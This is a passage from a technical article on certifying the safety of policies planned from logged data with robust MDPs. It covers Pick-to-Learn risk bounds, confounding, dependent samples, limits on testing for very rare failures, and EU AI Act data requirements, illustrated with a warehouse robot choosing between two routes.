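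$$N\varepsilon\,\Pr(K = k) = \delta\,\Pr(K > k),$$

where $K$ is the number of failures in $N$ independent trials that each fail with probability $\varepsilon$. For 49 runs, $\delta = 0.008$ and six picked runs, the simple argument certifies a success probability of 56% and the sharper theorem 67%. With no picked runs, the theorem certifies 87%.

Paccagnan and colleagues applied this to a drone that had to reach a target within 64 steps while avoiding obstacles in gusty wind. They used an interval MDP only to propose policies, so its intervals did not have to contain the true probabilities and could be much narrower than usual. With 50 recorded wind sequences, the certified success probability averaged more than 64% over 100 repetitions. The standard approach, whose interval MDP must contain the true model, certified 38% from the same data. Pick-to-Learn also produced better policies, especially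 when there were few recordings.

The drone experiment did not compare Pick-to-Learn with the most obvious alternative, a held-out test. If the designers had held back 25 of the runs and the policy had succeeded on all of them, they could have certified a success rate of at least 82% at the same confidence level. With five failures, they could have certified about 55%. Unlike a held-out test, Pick-to-Learn can use all the data for design, but each run it picks loosens its risk bound. The bound can also be well above the actual risk. In a separate test on a simple linear system with 128 runs, the bound averaged 29.4% and the actual risk was 16.4%.

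Step 2 also requires a way to calculate how each run would have turned out under a new policy. For the drone, the program used the equations of motion and a record of the wind to replay the same gusts with different controls. A log of where the drone went under its old policy would not be enough. The method also needs many runs to certify very small risks. Certifying a failure probability below 0.1% at this confidence level takes more than 6,700 runs, even if the algorithm picks none of them.

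### What the user has to know

The alternatives replace some of the caution of a rectangular robust MDP with information or assumptions that the user has to supply:

| Method | What the user has to know | What the result guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Rectangular robust MDP | Every possible next state, and valid bounds for each action | A value that holds in every plausible model |
| Percentile criterion | A sound prior for the transition probabilities | A value that holds with a chosen posterior probability |
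| Budget of faults | Nominal probabilities, possible faults and how many can occur together | A value that holds with up to that many faults |
| Improvement on a baseline | The baseline policy, and error bounds for the model | Performance no worse than the baseline |
| Best-effort tie-break | The same as for a robust MDP | The same worst-case value, with no strictly dominating policy |
| Conditional value at risk | A model that gives every real outcome some probability, and a limit on how far run probabilities can be wrong | An expected reward that holds within that limit |
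| Pick-to-Learn | Independent runs that can be replayed under any policy | A bound on the risk of failure in a new run |

A team with a good simulator and recorded disturbances can use Pick-to-Learn without having to justify a prior or a list of faults. A hospital usually cannot replay its patients' histories under a different treatment, but it can use its doctors' current practice as a baseline. Where neither a simulator nor a trusted baseline exists, the robust MDP needs the fewest additional assumptions, and including the best-effort tie-break adds little overhead.

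## What must be known about the data before a safety-critical decision rests on it?

A robust MDP needs less outside information than the alternatives, but its guarantee still depends on where the data came from. Its intervals account only for chance variation in the sample, so the analyst must check for anything else that could make the sample misleading.

### Trials of the actions the policy uses

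A log of a million steps may not contain a single trial of the action a new policy depends on. A robust planner avoids such an action if it can. If it can't, the worst-case value may be close to zero, and a better algorithm won't raise it.

An analyst needs to know how many times each action was tried in each state the policy will visit. To find out, the analyst can simulate the policy in the estimated model and list the state–action pairs it uses with their recorded trial counts. If every run passes through one pair with only 20 trials, all without failure, the 13.9% upper bound on that step's failure rate limits the guarantee for the whole run, however many trials the other steps have. The list should also include states one mistake away from the planned route, because simulations will rarely reach them if the model underestimates slips.

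The same list shows where to collect more data. Badings and colleagues call for methods that predict how much one more sample of a transition would change its uncertainty set. For the two routes, a short calculation shows that one more clean crossing lowers the upper bound by about 0.6 percentage points for route B and about 0.004 points for route A.

### Why operators chose each action

Suppose the operators send the robot along route B only when they can see that no forklifts are working there, but they do not record the forklifts in the log. The robot never fails in a clear aisle. Forklifts are working there 30% of the time, and the robot would fail in 20% of crossings made then. The log will contain no failures on route B, however long the operators keep it, but a policy of always taking route B would fail in 6% of crossings, twice the rate of route A. A robust planner given 20,000 recorded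 crossings would put route B's risk below 0.015% and choose that route.

Forklift traffic is an unmeasured confounder here, meaning an unrecorded factor that influences both the action and the outcome. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) distinguishes two probabilities. One is $p(y \mid x, a)$, the probability of outcome $y$ among past cases in context $x$ where somebody chose action $a$. The other is $p(y \mid x, do(a))$, the probability of the same outcome if somebody assigns action $a$ regardless of the hidden factor. A planner needs $p(y \mid x, do(a))$, but a sampled average estimates $p(y \mid x, a)$. A confounder therefore makes even the average for a single use wrong. The humid days in the brake example left that average correct because nobody chose the brake according to the weather.

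The bias can grow quickly with the number of decisions, as Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2020), in *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding*, show with an artificial example. A coin toss settles the outcome in advance and the actions have no effect on it, but the people choosing the actions know how the coin landed. Let $\Gamma$ be the largest factor by which this knowledge can change the odds of choosing one action over another. If $\Gamma = 2$, they choose action 1 in 59% of cases that will end well and 41% of those that will end badly. After $T$ decisions, an evaluation that ignores the hidden factor gives the policy "always take action 1" a success rate of

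$$\frac{\Gamma^{T/2}}{1+\Gamma^{T/2}}.$$

This is 59% for one decision and 97% for ten. The true rate is 50%, and no amount of data would correct the estimate.

*Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2020) concludes that confounded data can only place bounds on a policy's value, and that these bounds depend on how strong the analyst assumes the hidden factor to be. Namkoong and colleagues suggest choosing this assumed strength, $\Gamma$, with the people who made the original decisions.

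Suppose, in their model, that unrecorded knowledge can at most double the odds of choosing one route over the other. The odds of failure on route B could then be up to twice as high in situations where operators chose route A as in those where they chose route B. This raises route B's upper bound from 13.9% to 24.2%. Route A's bound rises only from 4.0% to 4.1%, because operators took it on 98% of crossings. If operators never use route B when forklifts are about, no finite $\Gamma$ applies and the log gives no bound for those times.

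Policy comparisons are easier to trust when a hidden factor affects only one decision. In a simulation of sepsis treatment, Namkoong and colleagues let an unrecorded factor influence whether doctors gave antibiotics on arrival, after which the simulated doctors followed standard protocols. The data came from a model with $\Gamma = 5$. With a simple bound, an analyst could determine whether starting with antibiotics was better only when allowing for $\Gamma$ up to 1.75. With the researchers' tighter bound, the analyst could do so up to 5.6. They also found that beyond about ten decisions, too few recorded runs resembled the policy under evaluation to give reliable estimates.

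*Offline Policy Evaluation and Optimization under Confounding* (2022) notes that earlier guarantees most often assume memoryless confounders, roughly meaning that the hidden factor takes a fresh value at each step. Forklift traffic might come close to meeting this assumption over a week of crossings, but a patient's undiagnosed heart failure violates it because it can influence every treatment decision during a hospital stay.

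No calculation on the log alone can rule out confounding. An analyst can ask operators what they looked at before they acted, and start recording it. Once the robot can detect forklifts at the entrance, their presence can become part of the state. Assigning some actions at random is a stronger check. If route B fails more often on randomly assigned crossings than on those the operators chose, a hidden factor probably explains the difference, and the randomised records give a better estimate.

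### Runs, days and independent trials

If an MDP's states are defined so that the next state depends only on the current state and action, even trials from a single run count as independent samples. They stop being independent when an unrecorded condition, such as a worn wheel, lasts for several steps. The sampled average may still be correct, but the intervals around it are too narrow, so a robust policy has less protection than its stated confidence level implies.

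Comparing failure counts across days can reveal whether crossings are dependent. Suppose the 1,000 crossings of route A took place on 50 days, with 20 crossings on each. If the crossings were independent, with a failure rate of 3%, the number of failures per day would average 0.6 and have a variance of about 0.58. If the 30 failures came from three days with ten failures each, the variance would be about 5.6. Dividing the number of crossings by the ratio of the second variance to the first gives a rough effective sample size. Here the ratio is nearly ten, so the 1,000 crossings provide about as much information as 100 independent ones, and route A's upper bound rises from 4.0% to about 7.5%.

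When there are too few days for this comparison, the analyst should report the number of days alongside the number of trials.

Dependence also affects validation. If an analyst splits the data at random by individual step, steps from the same bad day end up in both the calibration and the validation sample. The policy then appears to work on new data, although both samples share the conditions of that day. Assigning each whole day to one sample or the other avoids this.

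### Changes over time

Badings and colleagues point out that a system can change suddenly, when hardware fails or rain starts, or gradually, as parts wear and motors overheat. Other people or machines may also adapt to the new policy. If the robot starts using route B every day, forklift drivers may learn to avoid it or may stop giving way. The intervals estimated from the old log may then no longer contain the true transition probabilities.

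Before deployment, the analyst can compare early and late records and use the most recent period for validation. After deployment, someone has to keep monitoring the system. Badings and colleagues ask how many unlikely runs should be enough to conclude that a system's probabilities have changed. For route A, the certified failure rate is 4.0%. If that rate still held, the probability of nine or more failures in the next 100 crossings would be about 2%, so nine failures would be a reasonable trigger for an investigation.

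The trigger is slow to detect moderate changes. If the failure rate had doubled from 3% to 6%, the next 100 crossings would contain nine or more failures only about 15% of the time. Lowering the threshold catches more changes but also causes more false alarms, particularly if the operator repeats the check every week.

### Outcomes missing from the log

A robust policy does not protect against an outcome missing from the analyst's list of possible next states, and data alone cannot show whether an unobserved outcome is impossible or just rare. To rule an outcome out, an engineer needs a physical reason, such as an interlock that cuts the motor when a gate opens, and evidence that the interlock works.

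A method that goes back to Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good gives a rough warning that the list of recorded outcomes may be incomplete. The probability that the next trial will produce a new outcome is approximately the number of outcomes seen exactly once, divided by the number of trials. If 1,000 recorded steps include five such outcomes, there is about a 0.5% chance that the next step will lead somewhere new. When every recorded outcome has occurred many times, the estimate is zero, but a one-in-a-million failure could still be missing from the list.

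### How the states were defined

If a state groups situations that behave differently, the estimated transition probabilities will be wrong however large the sample. An analyst can check for this by comparing next-state frequencies across histories, operators, machines or sites. These frequencies should not differ if the state contains everything that matters.

The recorded state may also include information that was not available when the decision was made. Suppose staff inspect the floor after each crossing and enter its condition under the crossing's start time. A planner using this log can produce a policy that avoids route B when the floor is wet, but the robot at the entrance has no information about the floor's condition. Neither robust planning nor validation on a sample from the same log will reveal the mistake. To find it, the analyst has to compare the time of each measurement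 with the time of the decision.

It also helps to repeat planning with several reasonable definitions of the states. In the sepsis study by Gottesman and colleagues, regrouping the same patients changed most of the recommended treatments, which suggests they depended on an arbitrary choice. In model learning, software infers the states instead. Badings and colleagues note that existing versions for MDPs use point estimates of the probabilities and assume that states can be identified uniquely, meaning that an action and the observation that follows it determine the next state. This assumption fails when two different situations look the same in the records.

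### How long it takes to test for very rare failures

Even data with none of these faults are insufficient when the permitted failure rate is very low. A common requirement for civil airliners is fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) calculate in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that even at that limit, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

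By the rule of three, it takes about 3 billion hours without a failure to show at 95% confidence that a failure rate is below one per billion hours. One unit running day and night would need about 340,000 years. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, used a stricter target of one failure in a billion flights of ten hours each. A system that just met it would run for an average of 10 billion hours before failing:

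| Units on test | Expected time to the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Butler and Finelli thought that the cost of such systems would rarely allow more than ten units. They also examined whether engineers could fix faults as they appeared and extrapolate the improvement. For six experimental programs, finding the last fault that had to be removed would have taken 45,000 to 680,000 years of testing at normal speed.

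*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculates how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that their death rate is no higher than that of existing traffic. American roads had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so showing this at 95% confidence would take 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. If the software changed in any important way during that time, the earlier miles might no longer count as evidence.

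### Prior evidence, simulation and design

Engineers rarely start from complete ignorance, so prior evidence might shorten the test. Littlewood and Strigini describe beliefs about the failure rate by a gamma distribution with parameters $a$ and $b$. After $t_0$ hours without a failure, the probability of surviving another $t$ hours is

$$\left(\frac{b+t_0}{b+t_0+t}\right)^{a}.$$

For an observer with no prior knowledge, the probability that a system that has run for $t_0$ hours without failing will run for another $t$ hours is $t_0/(t_0+t)$. After 1,000 hours without failure, the system has an even chance of running for another 1,000 hours and a 99% chance of running for another ten. An engineer who concludes from a 1,000-hour test that the median time to failure is a million hours must essentially have believed it before the test started.

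That belief needs evidence of its own. If a company has built ten similar products and all ten met their targets, Littlewood and Strigini's formula for an observer without prior knowledge gives an 11 in 12 chance that the next one will too. The remaining 8% chance of missing the target is far too high for a safety-critical system. The formula also assumes that the new product is comparable with the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini found no accepted way to measure similarity between software products.

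Even when an expert is highly confident in a dependability claim, the probability of failure could also be much higher than the claim states. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) argue for treating this confidence formally in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*. Suppose an expert is 99% sure that a system fails in fewer than one in 100,000 uses. If nothing is known about how the system behaves when the claim is wrong, it might then fail every time. The overall probability of failure could therefore be about 1%, a thousand times the figure in the claim.

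Simulation can greatly increase the number of trials. With 10,000 computers, each running 100 times faster than real time, 3 billion hours of testing take about four months. Systems that make few decisions gain the most. Butler and Finelli calculated that, at a tenth of a second per test, meeting their target would take 1.14 million years for a controller that makes ten decisions a second, but only about 16 months for one that makes one decision a day. They doubted that slow systems could be tested this quickly, partly because checking each answer also takes time.

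Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in their retrospective *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests feasible, but say the main doubt then shifts to the test equipment and the program that judges whether each answer is correct. When a policy is computed from data, the simulator's transition probabilities may also be wrong, and more simulated runs would not reveal the error.

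Arguing from design means trying to rule out failures instead of counting them. One approach is to have separate teams write versions of the same program, so that the others can outvote a faulty one. If three versions each failed once in 10,000 uses, and failed independently, two would fail together about three times in 100 million uses. Butler and Finelli argued that nobody can confirm independence at such low failure rates. Littlewood and Strigini report experiments in which using several versions improved reliability, but by much less than independence would imply. Versions can fail together because some inputs are hard for every team.

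Mathematical proof avoids this problem, but it applies to a description of the system and its surroundings. The proofs about ACAS X, for instance, hold only if the pilot complies and the other aircraft moves as assumed. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) suggest treating proofs and careful development as evidence that a component has no faults at all. If engineers could justify 99.9% confidence that it has none, the chance of a fault causing a failure would be at most 0.1%, however long the component runs. They regret that nobody systematically records how often "proved" properties turn out to be false, since such records would help justify that confidence.

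The dispute is partly about what to do when no feasible test can demonstrate the required reliability. Some engineers conclude that certification should rely on good practice, without quantifying reliability. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, replies that quantification is possible in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Standards are therefore unlikely to require it, so a developer who only follows them may miss opportunities to reduce risk. Littlewood and Strigini also reject any fixed limit on the reliability that can be shown, because simple systems allow stronger evidence than complex ones. Where the evidence falls short, they would openly relax the requirement, as a social decision about acceptable risk.

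For many robots, testing can support claims of failure rates of about one in a thousand or one in ten thousand. Claims of much lower rates need a physical or logical reason why the failure cannot happen, and a good record of ordinary operation is not such a reason. The same standard should also apply to estimated MDPs.

### What rules and standards require

Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act requires the training, validation and testing data for high-risk AI systems to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the intended purpose. The data must also reflect the setting in which people will use the system. Providers must consider where the data came from, what they assume the data measure, and which gaps remain.

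A log of route B that covers only quiet periods would probably not meet these criteria if the robot will use the route all day. Article 10 sets no minimum number of trials or confidence level, and it does not mention confounding or dependent samples by name. A provider therefore has to turn "sufficiently representative" into checks like those above.

As of December 2026, Article 10 is law but does not yet apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act, citing the late arrival of technical standards as one reason. According to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*, the rules for high-risk systems apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027 and to systems built into products from 2 August 2028. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which reproduces the official text, shows that the amendments came into force on 27 July 2026 and left the criteria for quality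 and representativeness unchanged.

The amended Act limits Article 10 in three ways. If a system involves no training of an AI model, Article 10 covers only the testing data. Estimating transition probabilities from a log would probably count as training, but the Act does not specifically address planners that do this. Article 10 also does not apply directly to products under the laws in Section B of the Act's Annex I, which in the original 2024 version included those on motor vehicles and civil aviation. For products under the laws in Section A, the European Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify where equivalent sector rules can replace some requirements.

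In 2024 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency published a second version of its guidance on machine learning. Under this guidance, developers define the conditions in which the system will operate, show that their data are complete and representative for those conditions, and keep test data separate from training data. The guidance is not binding, and it covers supervised and unsupervised learning but not reinforcement learning. In November 2025 the agency began consulting on more formal specifications.

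ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles published in 2022, covers hazards that arise even when nothing is broken, for example because a sensor does not work reliably in low sun. It sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Developers must show that the risk from the known hazardous scenarios is acceptable, and search for unknown ones until the remaining risk is acceptable too. In an MDP, an unknown hazardous scenario may be a missing next state or a condition that the state definition does not include. The standard is voluntary unless a law or contract refers to it.

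### A data report for the two routes

An estimated MDP should come with a short report on its data. For the robot, the log supplies the counts. Suppose that the dates, an inspection of the site and interviews with the operators supply the rest:

| Content of the report | Route A | Route B |
|---|---|---|
| Trials, failures and 95% upper bound | 1,000 trials, 30 failures, 4.0% | 20 trials, no failures, 13.9% |
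| Reason for choosing the route | Normal route | Only when the aisle looked clear |
| Grouping of the trials | 50 days, failures not clustered | 2 days |
| Stability | No trend over a year | Unknown, both days in one week |
| Possible outcomes never recorded | Blocked aisle | Blocked aisle, collision with a forklift |
| Conditions known at the entrance | Floor wet or dry | Floor wet or dry, forklifts not recorded |
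| Conditions without data | None found | Wet floor, forklifts at work |
| Intended use | All day, all year | All day, all year |

These data support using route A if a failure rate of up to 4.0% is acceptable. They do not support using route B all day, because every recorded crossing took place in a clear aisle on a dry floor, and the 13.9% bound applies at most to those conditions.

The operators could record forklift traffic and assign route B at random to some crossings over many days, with someone ready to stop the robot. After about 75 crossings without a failure, route B's upper bound would fall below route A's 4.0%, and a robust planner using these bounds would switch to route B, even though route B's real failure rate could still be nearly 4%. If the plant allowed no more than one failure in a million crossings, the operators would need about 3 million crossings without a failure,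 or a barrier that keeps the forklifts and the robot apart.
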